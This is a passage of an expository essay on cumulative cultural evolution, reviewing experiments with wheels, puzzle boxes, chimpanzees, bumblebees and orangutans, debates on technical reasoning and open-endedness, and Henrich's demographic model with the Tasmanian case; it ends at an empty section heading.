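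Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, found a similar advantage in the laboratory. Their participants designed arrowheads on a computer, and a hidden formula gave each design a score of up to 1,000. In two later rounds, people who could look at better designs than their own averaged 822 and 797, while people who worked alone averaged 626 and 639. A third group could look only at designs worse than their own. They averaged 638 and 627, no better than people who worked alone, even though simulations showed that the failures contained useful information. People gained far more from copying success than from working out what other people's failures implied. However, the formula was arbitrary, so knowledge of real arrowheads could not help anyone.

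Copying successful people, or payoff-biased copying, works only if learners can see who is successful. Improvement is slower when results are noisy or delayed, as *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026) notes. Payoff-biased copying therefore explains bows, which anyone can test in an afternoon, better than it explains manioc processing, where the harm may take years to appear.

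### The wheel experiments

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a real object could improve while its makers' understanding stayed the same. They built a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could be set in 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Two principles determine the wheel's speed. It spins more easily when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is high and to the right, because the falling weights help to turn it. The fastest wheel is a compromise between the two, since moving a weight outwards for a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

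Students in Lille took part in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first student saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. Scores on the prediction test did not rise, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

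In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, only six covered both principles, and 18 covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about one principle came to understand that principle better and the other worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

The students did have some useful intuitions, though. Most of their wheels had a centre of mass in a sensible place, and Derex and his colleagues accept that such intuitions sped up the improvement. They showed that a tool can improve without its makers understanding it any better, but not that people with no understanding would have done as well.

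François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues suspected that the prediction test was faulty. It offered three answers to each question: the first wheel, the second wheel or no difference. "No difference" was always wrong, so students who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often could lose up to a third of their marks. They rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. The team reports in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that this time understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

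A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants and concluded that the prediction test measures the wrong thing. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they found no relation between test scores and the speed of people's wheels. But people with faster wheels wrote better theories, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Participants had practised building wheels, while the test asked them to compare pictures of wheels, which is a different skill.

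This is a fair criticism of the original test, but the theories are an imperfect measure too. Each participant had read the previous one's theory, so a good explanation could have spread down the chain by copying, as a good wheel could. Seeing a fast wheel may also have helped participants form a better theory, rather than the theory helping them build the wheel.

Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the set-up can reveal much about prehistory. Participants, who had learned physics at school, moved sliders on a screen, and many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. They could adjust four weights but could not invent anything, whereas a bowmaker is not limited to preset adjustments.

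The Lille team also did not test anyone who had 25 attempts alone, the total for a chain of five. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, compared individuals and chains with equal numbers of attempts on a different task. People had five minutes to build a basket from everyday materials and carry as much rice in it as they could. Ten people built six baskets each on their own. Others worked in chains of six and, depending on their group, could inspect earlier baskets, watch them being built or get advice from previous builders. The baskets improved by similar amounts in all four groups. Advice mainly made them sturdier, with one basket in 50 breaking, compared with 10 to 15 in the other groups.

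So both a short chain and one persistent person can improve a simple object. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran a closer test of the claim about the Inuit, using a computer game in which players produced virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. The experiment also showed that human reasoning was important for producing innovations in the first place.

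### The technical-reasoning account

Osiurak's team bases its objection on a broader theory. In *The elephant in the room* (2020), Osiurak and Reynaud argue that research on cumulative culture has concentrated on social skills such as imitation and teaching and has neglected people's ability to think about physical objects, which they call *technical reasoning*. This ability draws on mechanical knowledge from experience, for example that a sharp edge cuts softer material or that a long lever multiplies force.

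On their account, people use technical reasoning when they copy as well as when they invent. Someone who watches a toolmaker works out what each step does to the material and then finds her own way of producing the same effect, rather than recording a series of hand movements. This would help to explain how techniques survive imperfect demonstrations, since a learner can fill in what she missed. But she can do this only if she can tell what the missing step was for, which Burke and Wills could not.

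Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, looked for signs of this in the brain by scanning people as they watched videos of toolmaking. In some videos the toolmaker only worked, and in others he also pointed out important steps. A third kind showed only the tool at three stages of its making, so viewers had to infer the process. In control videos, someone moved objects around without making anything.

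Earlier studies had linked reasoning about tools to area PF, in the left parietal lobe towards the back of the brain, and to part of the left frontal lobe. Bluet and colleagues expected both regions to be active during all three kinds of toolmaking video. Both were active when the toolmaker taught, but only area PF was noticeably active when he simply worked. Neither was noticeably active when viewers saw only the three stages.

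That failure matters because viewers who have no actions to copy should need technical reasoning most. Bluet and colleagues think their experiment may not have really tested this, since viewers saw each stage for a few seconds and could not take the tool apart. This is plausible, but the prediction remains unconfirmed. Their positive results suggest that people think about mechanics while watching someone make a tool. They do not show that this thinking improves what people learn, which Bluet and colleagues say future studies need to test.

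### Tracking

Pinker's best examples of causal reasoning come from hunting, and tracking is the most persuasive. San hunters of the Kalahari use arrows that come apart when they hit. *Orb-web spider Argiope (Araneidae) as indigenous arrow poison* describes how the poisoned front section stays in the animal and the main shaft drops to the ground, where the hunter finds it and knows he hit the animal. He then has to follow a wounded animal he may not be able to see. Tracks are often faint or missing, so he guesses where the animal was heading and in what condition, looks for signs where they should be if he is right, and revises the guess if he finds none.

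A hunter tracking an antelope needs inherited knowledge about hoofprints and animal habits, but he has to apply it to a case that nobody has met before. Tracking is therefore strong evidence that foragers reason well about causes, but weaker evidence about where their tools came from, since an excellent tracker may still make his bow the way his uncle did.

Archaeologists sometimes try to infer reasoning from tools. *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa* (2026) reports poison on arrowheads from 60,000 years ago. Because such poison acts slowly and out of sight, the researchers who found it conclude that the hunters must have planned ahead and reasoned about causes, even without knowing any chemistry. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* makes a similar case for the bow, which depends on energy stored in bent wood. Derex and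 his colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because a sophisticated tool may be the product of many small improvements that nobody fully understood. The poison is the stronger example, because hunters who used it had to connect a shot with a death some time later, or they would not have followed the animal.

### When conditions change

People can copy a technique without understanding it, and it will work as long as the situation stays the same. O'Madagain and Tomasello imagine an apprentice who has watched adults wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. She thinks the sinew holds the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting on impact. Later she moves somewhere without sinew and uses a copper ring instead. The tip stays on, but the shaft splits at the first hit. If she had known what the sinew was for, she might have chosen a cloth wrapping.

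Real hunters often make such substitutions successfully. *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San* found that hunters in Namibia make their weapons to a fairly uniform pattern but readily adopt new materials that are more convenient or work better. They have replaced bone arrow points with metal ones and, more recently, traditional quivers with plastic pipes. This suggests they know what the parts are for, at least well enough to recognise a good replacement.

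An apprentice with plenty of arrows could find a substitute without understanding why it works, by trying one material after another until the shafts stopped splitting. Reasons become more valuable when failure does more harm. O'Madagain and Tomasello give the example of choosing a knot for a canoe. The only practical test may be a storm, and a village that ties its canoes badly will lose them. A good explanation of why one knot holds lets people choose it without taking that risk.

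If this is right, people should teach differently in stable and changing conditions. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman tested this in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025), using chains of participants who left instructions for those after them. When the task stayed the same, people more often passed on procedures. When it kept changing, they tended to explain which outcomes were valuable and what caused them. A procedure is easy to learn and saves the learner from having to work out what to do from the goal and the causes, but it stops working when the task changes.

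The West Greenland kayak keel is an example of people adapting to change with only partial understanding. Jens Reimer saw that hunters with guns needed a steadier boat, but the design that worked came about by accident.

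## What does human culture have that animal cultures lack?

Many animals learn from one another, and some groups keep local traditions for generations. The Japanese primatologist Kinji Imanishi argued in 1952 that monkeys have culture in this sense. Western researchers began to agree on a similarly broad definition only in the early 2000s, according to *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* (Hansen and Fuentes, 2026). Even then, they usually held that only humans have cumulative culture.

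### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues built a puzzle box to find out which abilities make cumulative culture possible (*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, 2012). Sliding a door released a reward. Pressing a button then let the door slide further and release a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four. All three species worked in groups so that a solution could spread from whoever found it.

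| | Children | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 35 | 33 | one group of about 20 |
| Time each group had | 2.5 hours | 30 hours | 53 hours |
| Reached stage 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Got no further than stage 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In each of four other groups of chimpanzees, the researchers first trained one female to open all three stages. Watching her did not help her companions much.

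The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases in which one child taught another, always in words, such as "push that button there", and 215 in which a child gave away a sticker. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food. Only the children usually repeated what they had just seen someone do. Of the 15 children who reached the last stage, nine had received teaching, 11 had received stickers and 11 had mostly copied what they saw. Of the eight who made no progress, seven had none of this support.

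The team also checked whether something simpler held the animals back. High-ranking chimpanzees did not monopolise the box, and theft of rewards did not discourage solvers. The chimpanzees were not content with carrot either, since they poked stalks through small holes in the doors 29 times, always aiming for the best food available.

Dean and colleagues concluded that spoken teaching, imitation and generosity together make cumulative culture possible, but they had only observed that these behaviours accompanied success. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets.

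The experiment also didn't test children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, including Dean and Kendal, later gave 35 children the same box to work on alone for up to 20 minutes each (*Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, 2020). Nine reached the last stage, and seven of those did it twice. The difference between these nine and the 15 in the original groups is small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer at the first stage, which 19 of the lone children never opened, compared with eight in the groups. Being with others may simply have encouraged children to try.

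A quarter of the children solved the whole box alone in 20 minutes, while only one chimpanzee in 33 solved it in 30 hours with company. An adult had told the lone children that the stickers got better and better, and they probably knew buttons and dials from home. Even allowing for these advantages, part of the gap seems to lie in what individuals can do without help, which fits Pinker's account better than Dean and colleagues' original conclusion did.

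Reindl and colleagues also pointed out that researchers use two definitions of cumulative culture. The *process* definition requires only that a skill improve as it passes between individuals. The *product* definition also requires a result that no individual could invent alone. Tomasello and Boyd both use the product definition, and the puzzle box does not meet it, at least for children. A harder box might meet it. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes one with four levels, the upper two of which required children to make tools. Groups solved these two levels and lone children did not, but the groups and the lone children did not have the same amount of time.

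### Animals that learn what they did not invent

To apply the product definition to animals, researchers check that no individual works out a skill unaided, then train one to perform it and see whether others pick it up. Reindl's co-author Claudio Tennie and others have predicted that apes will fail this test. According to their *zone of latent solutions* hypothesis, ape traditions consist of behaviours that any ape could reinvent. Watching others may draw an ape's attention to a place or an object, but the ape then works out the technique for itself.

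Two teams published such tests in March 2024. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave peanut-dispensing boxes to 66 chimpanzees in two sanctuary groups in Zambia. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it back. None managed it in three months, although about 75 balls lay nearby and the animals wanted the peanuts enough to break off the lid. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and keepers never found a ball inside.

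The researchers then trained one female in each group. Within two months 14 other chimpanzees had learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes, and those who watched more tended to learn sooner. But one chimpanzee, named Jacky, saw it done 239 times and never succeeded.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a two-step task. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and uncover sugar solution. Bees in three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and opened none. This was a fair trial, because a bumblebee forages for only about eight days of its life on average. Trainers could teach bees to push the blue tab only by temporarily putting a reward under it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence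 by foraging alongside a trained one, without ever getting that extra reward.

All five had followed a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the bees learned anything if their demonstrator pushed the tabs in separate movements. A bee that stayed close behind a squeezing demonstrator more or less made the movement itself, so it could learn the sequence without imitating in any demanding sense. It is also unclear whether the animals in the chimpanzee experiment copied the technique or only learned which objects mattered.

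Both results count against the claim that only humans can learn what they could not invent. They are weaker evidence that animals accumulate culture, because people designed the boxes and trained the first animals, and no chimpanzee or bee then built a further skill on the one it had learned. Bumblebee colonies in temperate regions also die out every year. The young queens that survive may have had little chance to learn from experienced bees, so a tradition would have to start again each spring.

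### What a young orangutan has to know

In *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025) asked whether an animal could learn everything it needs on its own, even if each item is easy to learn. An adult orangutan at their site in Sumatra eats about 250 different foods. Researchers cannot raise wild orangutans in isolation, so the team built a simulation from more than 12 years of observations.

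Each simulated orangutan starts out knowing no foods and visits about 27 feeding places a day until age 15. If it knows the food there, it eats. Otherwise it explores the food or moves on, and after enough exploration it adds the food to its diet. The chance of exploring depends on its age and company, as it does in the wild. Young orangutans explored food in 34% of cases in the hour before they watched another orangutan closely, called *peering*, and in 68% of cases in the hour after.

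When the simulated animals could use every kind of social learning, 78.4% acquired an adult-like diet, which the team defined as at least 223 foods. Without peering, 1.6% did. When the team also removed close company, none did, although each animal still visited about 148,000 feeding places, including those its mother led it to.

These percentages make peering look more important than it was. Without it, the animals still learned about 214 foods on average, only 12 fewer than with it, but that put nearly all of them just below the threshold. Removing close company as well reduced the average much further, to about 154. In the model, orangutans also do not explore more when a poor diet leaves them hungry. Howard-Spink and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that exploring without guidance is dangerous because the forest contains many poisonous plants.

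If the simulation is right, orangutan culture holds more knowledge than one animal would gather alone. Boyd and colleagues say the same of Inuit know-how. But most of the orangutans' cultural knowledge consists of simple, separate facts about food, while an Inuit bow combines many pieces of knowledge in one object.

### Do animal traditions improve?

Some animal traditions seem to improve over time. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque named Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within ten years macaques were dipping them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging private pools where others could not steal the food. In an experiment with homing pigeons, pairs found efficient routes faster when researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. Bridges and colleagues, who describe both cases, note that a single pigeon could in principle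 have found the same route. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists further claims for crows, baboons, bighorn sheep and moose.

After more than 30 years of research on wild chimpanzees, Christophe Boesch argued that their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey and termites are cumulative too, because local refinements seem to build on more widespread methods. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers have inferred this history from present differences between groups and have not observed it.

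Chimpanzees may change their traditions slowly because they are reluctant to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of getting a food token out of a box and then saw a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Few switched until the experimenters made the old method much less efficient. By contrast, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* that most children aged three to five switched to a better method they had seen. Dean's chimpanzees were less conservative and kept trying buttons and dials after solving the first stage, perhaps because they had spent less time practising one routine.

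### Open-ended culture

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that cumulative change and faithful transmission are unlikely to explain why human culture is so powerful, because other species have both. To find out what does, they compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other forms of inheritance. *Epigenetic inheritance* passes on chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the genes themselves. *Parental effects* occur when a parent's condition or behaviour influences its young.

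ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* uses the leafcutter ant as an example of culture. A young queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. The example is odd because the fungus changed, rather than anything the ants had learned. But it shows that useful changes can build up outside an animal's own genes.

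The wider comparison helps to rule out explanations. If animals share a feature with humans but have never produced anything like human technology, that feature is not enough to explain the difference. Morgan and Feldman weigh seven candidates:

- whether offspring can inherit what their parents acquired during life
- whom individuals can inherit from
- whether new variants arise at random or in response to a problem
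- how wide a range of things can be inherited
- the effects on how well individuals function
- the effects on the spread of their genes
- the effects on the course of evolution

Human culture is *open-ended*, meaning that it can keep producing new kinds of traits without reaching a ceiling. Epigenetic changes and parental effects can also accumulate, but according to Morgan they eventually run into limits and stop. For instance, an epigenetic change can make a gene more or less active, but it cannot add a new gene.

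Morgan and Feldman suggest that the limit on animal cultures is how animals think. Morgan gives the example of making breakfast for his sons, which requires getting out the pots and bowls, combining the ingredients, cooking them and serving the food. Each of these subgoals has its own steps, which must come in the right order. If an animal cannot represent subgoals or long sequences, its culture cannot include techniques that depend on them, however faithfully it copies.

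A problem for this view is that nobody can observe that a culture has no limit. A tradition that changes very slowly looks much like one that has stopped changing. Early humans made broadly similar stone handaxes for over a million years, and an observer at the time might well have concluded that their culture had reached its limit. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* that human culture was limited then and became open-ended only in recent evolutionary history. They may be right, but we cannot tell from the handaxes alone whether the limit lay in people's minds or in their circumstances.

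A computer model by Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, suggests that circumstances matter. It represents a society's culture as one string of 0s and 1s, and the problems the society is trying to solve as another. The closer the match, the more effective the culture:

effectiveness = 1 − (smallest number of single-digit edits that turns one string into the other ÷ length of the longer string)

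Suppose the problems are 1010 and the culture is 1000. One edit would make them match, so effectiveness is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Once the culture becomes 1010, effectiveness is 1, and the culture can usefully grow only if the society takes on new problems, say 101011. Effectiveness then falls to 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, until the culture adapts.

In the model, harder problems can bring in more resources, but a more complex culture takes more resources to maintain. A society that runs out can no longer change, and most simulated societies ended up this way. Growth continued only when culture and problems adapted to each other while enough random change kept disrupting the fit between them. Because the model contains no individuals, it cannot show which mental abilities people need, but it suggests that a species could have those abilities and its culture could still stop growing.

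### What language adds

Language could remove several limits on what a culture can contain, partly because speakers can combine familiar words to describe unfamiliar things. Someone who knows ten words for actions, ten for objects and ten for places can understand 1,000 different instructions (10 × 10 × 10). If each instruction had its own call, a learner would have to memorise 1,000 calls instead of 30 words.

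Speakers can also refer to things that are not present. A parent can warn a child about a plant that fruits in another season, and a boatbuilder can discuss a hull that nobody has built yet. Honeybees do something similar when they dance to indicate the distance and direction of food, but they cannot use the dance to explain how to build a better hive.

Language also makes teaching easier. In Dean's experiment, a child could pass on a discovery by telling someone to push a button, without giving up a turn at the box or waiting for the other child to notice. But much teaching works without language. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* lists simpler forms, such as letting a novice join in or practise, and notes that explicit instruction may be rare in some traditional societies.

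In 2015 Thomas Morgan, Natalie Uomini and colleagues tested how much speech helps people learn a prehistoric skill. They had 184 people learn to strike sharp flakes from a stone, as toolmakers did about 2.5 million years ago, and pass the skill from person to person in chains. Some learners saw only finished flakes, and others could also watch a toolmaker. The rest had a teacher. Some teachers could only adjust the learner's grip and slow down their own movements, others could also gesture, and a third group could speak as well. Learners who only watched did little better than those who saw only the flakes. Teaching improved performance, and teaching with speech improved it most.

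Morgan and his colleagues suggested that the earliest toolmakers had little teaching or language, which would explain why their tools changed so little for hundreds of thousands of years. The experiment is good evidence that speech makes learning faster, but weaker evidence about what early toolmakers needed. The participants were modern adults used to learning through speech, and they had only a few minutes to learn, while a young forager could watch and practise for years.

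It is also uncertain whether teaching or cumulative culture came first. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Dean and colleagues think that teaching and related abilities came first and produced cumulative culture. But teaching is worth the effort mainly when a skill is hard to learn, so as tools became more difficult, they may have favoured better teaching. Teaching and cumulative culture could also have encouraged each other.

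### When did accumulation begin?

Stone tools provide the longest record. In 2024 the anthropologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the distinct steps used to make stone tools over the last 3.3 million years. To estimate what is possible without cumulative culture, they did the same for tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking. These took one to six steps. Tools from before 1.8 million years ago stayed within that range, and those made between then and 600,000 years ago took four to seven. After that the number rose quickly, to as many as 18. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, if not earlier.

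It could well have been earlier, since wood, fibre and hide rarely survive, and people may have accumulated knowledge about plants or animals that left no trace in their tools. Also, counting the steps in a procedure measures its length, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to invent.

In *An empirically-based scenario*, Ivan Colagè and Francesco d'Errico used a different method, judging what kind of teaching or observation each of 103 Stone Age cultural traits would have required. They concluded that people could openly explain things by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and some speech, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for the emergence of modern language. The agreement on 600,000 years is encouraging, but both studies use the complexity of what people made to infer what they could learn. Colagè and d'Errico also acknowledge that a modern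 archaeologist may misjudge how hard a technique was for people who grew up with it.

Objects with symbolic meaning became much more common after 45,000 years ago, and one analysis that Colagè and d'Errico cite found that better preservation does not explain the increase. But some present-day African foragers, whose minds are fully modern, leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour. The increase is therefore poor evidence that the human mind changed at that time.

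If Paige and Perreault's date is right, cumulative culture is about twice as old as *Homo sapiens* and began more than half a million years before the lasting spread out of Africa. Its beginning alone therefore can't explain when humans became dominant.

### Is open-endedness a form of individual intelligence?

Individual minds are central to Morgan and Feldman's proposal. Breaking a goal into smaller goals and tracking their order is planning, which most people would count as part of intelligence. It also takes working memory, and if chimpanzees can hold only about two items in mind, as Read and colleagues estimate, long nested procedures may be beyond them. On this view, human culture differs from animal cultures because each participant can have thoughts that other animals can't, which is close to what Pinker believes.

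But people also learn from others which goals to pursue. Winters and Charbonneau treat needs, problems and goals as information that people pass on, as they pass on techniques. Jens Reimer got the goal of adding a rudder to a kayak from European ships. After their elders died, the Polar Inuit still wanted to build kayaks but no longer knew how.

Open-ended culture therefore probably requires both individuals who can nest one goal inside another and combine words into new sentences, and a population that keeps supplying them with techniques and problems. Once people have these abilities, there may be no fixed limit on the kinds of technique their culture can contain. Greater intelligence might then make the culture grow faster without making it more open-ended.

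## Does the number of connected people limit what a society can know?

The more people copy a good bow, the greater the chance that one of the copies will be better than the original. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a mathematical model that predicts how many people must learn from one another for a skill to improve, and how small a population must be for the skill to decline.

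### Henrich's model

In each generation of the model, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical learner falls short of that person by α (alpha), which is large for skills that are hard to learn. The learners' results also have a spread, β (beta), because they notice different things, make different mistakes and have different luck. If the spread is wide enough, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.

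Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of N results drawn from this curve lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the most common result, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The most common result is α below the person everyone copied. So from one generation to the next, the skill of the best person changes by

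−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Since everyone then copies the new best person, average skill changes at the same rate. It rises only if N is greater than

exp(α/β − 0.577),

where exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that β is 1, that α is 8 for a hard skill and 5 for an easy one, and that the number of connected learners falls from 4,000 to 800.

| | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
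|---|---|---|---|
| Hard skill (α = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Easy skill (α = 5) | about 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |

The hard skill, which had been improving, now gets worse every generation, while the easy one keeps improving, but more slowly. A shrinking population should therefore lose its most difficult techniques while its simple ones survive or even get better. Chance alone would not produce this pattern, since a small group can lose any technique, easy or hard, if the few people who know it happen to die.

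The formula lets a skill rise or fall forever, because α stays the same however good people become. But a more elaborate tool is probably harder to copy, so α should grow until improvement stops. Henrich assumes that a population in decline ends up with simpler techniques that it can maintain.

### Better learners or more learners?

The formula also implies how many more learners a society would need to offset a given loss of accuracy in learning. Nobody has measured this relationship in a real society.

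Multiplying the population by 2.7 raises ln N by 1, which adds β to the change in skill. Lowering α by β has the same effect. If all learners improved enough to lower α by three times β, the effect would equal that of a population 20 times as large. In the example, 800 people could keep improving the hard skill if α fell from 8 to 7, because improvement would then require only about 620 learners.

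Better learning can therefore make up for having far fewer people. Each doubling of the population adds only 0.69β, whether it goes from 400 to 800 or from 4 billion to 8 billion. Even an increase from 800 learners to 8 billion would add only about 16β. Henrich's model is one of the most influential arguments for the importance of population size, yet in it, how well each person learns matters at least as much.

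α is still not a measure of intelligence, because clearer teaching would also lower it, even if the learners were no cleverer. But if learners became more alike as well as more accurate, β would shrink. Suppose that α falls from 8 to 7 while β falls from 1 to 0.9. With 800 learners, the hard skill still declines by 0.46 per generation, because too few people make lucky mistakes.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. The rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and they remained isolated until Europeans arrived. Henrich uses an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at that time. He excludes children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given skill, which leaves about 800 learners. The example above uses this estimate of 800, but the earlier figure of 4,000 learners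 is invented.

When Europeans reached Tasmania, the people there had about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest toolkit on record. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 km away, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. At least part of the difference arose because Tasmanians lost tools they had once made. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, and none by about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period, which is consistent with the model because it allows easier skills to improve while harder ones decline.

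Fish bones disappear from Tasmania's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Some archaeologists suspect the older bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that his argument does not depend on fishing.

Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, so he explains the Tasmanians' loss of tools by their numbers and contacts. Others have suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort. For example, grease and ochre may have kept them warmer than clothing did. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and ate similar food. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed harpoons and sewn clothing, and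 they fished. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. By Henrich's formula, doubling the population makes only a modest difference, so contact was probably more important here than numbers.

Isolation could also have limited the toolkit without any decline in skill. Tasmanians could not learn about anything that mainlanders invented after the sea rose. The missing boomerangs and spear-throwers are therefore weak evidence for Henrich's most surprising prediction, that people in a small population gradually get worse at things they already know how to do. Only tools that Tasmanians once made and then abandoned can be evidence of such a loss.

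### The dispute over the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read was an early critic of Henrich's model. He pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies, as *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* recounts. In his reply to Henrich, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read accepts the mathematics but argues that applying it to hunter-gatherers requires an invalid assumption.

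In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues doubt that people generally copy the most skilled person, since many studies of small-scale societies find that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, population size has no effect on skill if everyone copies a parent or the most common behaviour. If people copy at random, population size affects skill only within a certain range.

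Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person in a proportion *p* of cases and a parent in the rest, the change in skill becomes

*p* × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

The skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain it stays the same. If *p* is 0.1, the hard skill in the example declines by 0.07 per generation instead of 0.74. But this version assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, since the change is zero when *p* is zero. If these children also tended to fall short of their parents, a population would need more learners to keep a skill from declining. The reply shows that the model can include some learning from parents, but not that such learning leaves the threshold unchanged.

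Henrich and colleagues are more convincing about how people learn. They argue that children first learn from their parents and later switch to someone else if that person is clearly better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. The Aka also recently adopted the crossbow, which they could not have learned from their parents alone.

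Researchers also dispute what "complex" means. The model, as applied to Tasmania, treats a technique as complex if it is hard to copy, but a tool may also be complex because its parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less when complexity is defined in the second way. Henrich and colleagues object that population size still matters in that model when learners copy the best person. In other cases, they say, the simulated copying errors are so large that learners end up with almost random designs, which no population could improve.

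The archaeological objection is harder to answer. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends to a point. Yet later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and necklaces of pierced shells, all of which were harder to make. If the model were right, they should have lost these skills first.

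But a simple tool can be part of a difficult craft. Henrich suggests that Tasmanians used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so the loss of the tools may reflect the loss of more complicated skills. This is possible but uncertain. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen and his co-authors said that they objected to using population size to explain the archaeological record, and had never rejected its relevance outright. The two sides are therefore closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Tasmania may still be an example of what the model describes, but it is poor evidence that the model is true.

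There is better evidence that a skill can decline in the way Henrich describes. In 2015 the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their results followed a Gumbel distribution more closely than an ordinary bell curve. Bell used these results to estimate α and β, and concluded that the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact, and weavers had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

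### Do larger societies have more tools?

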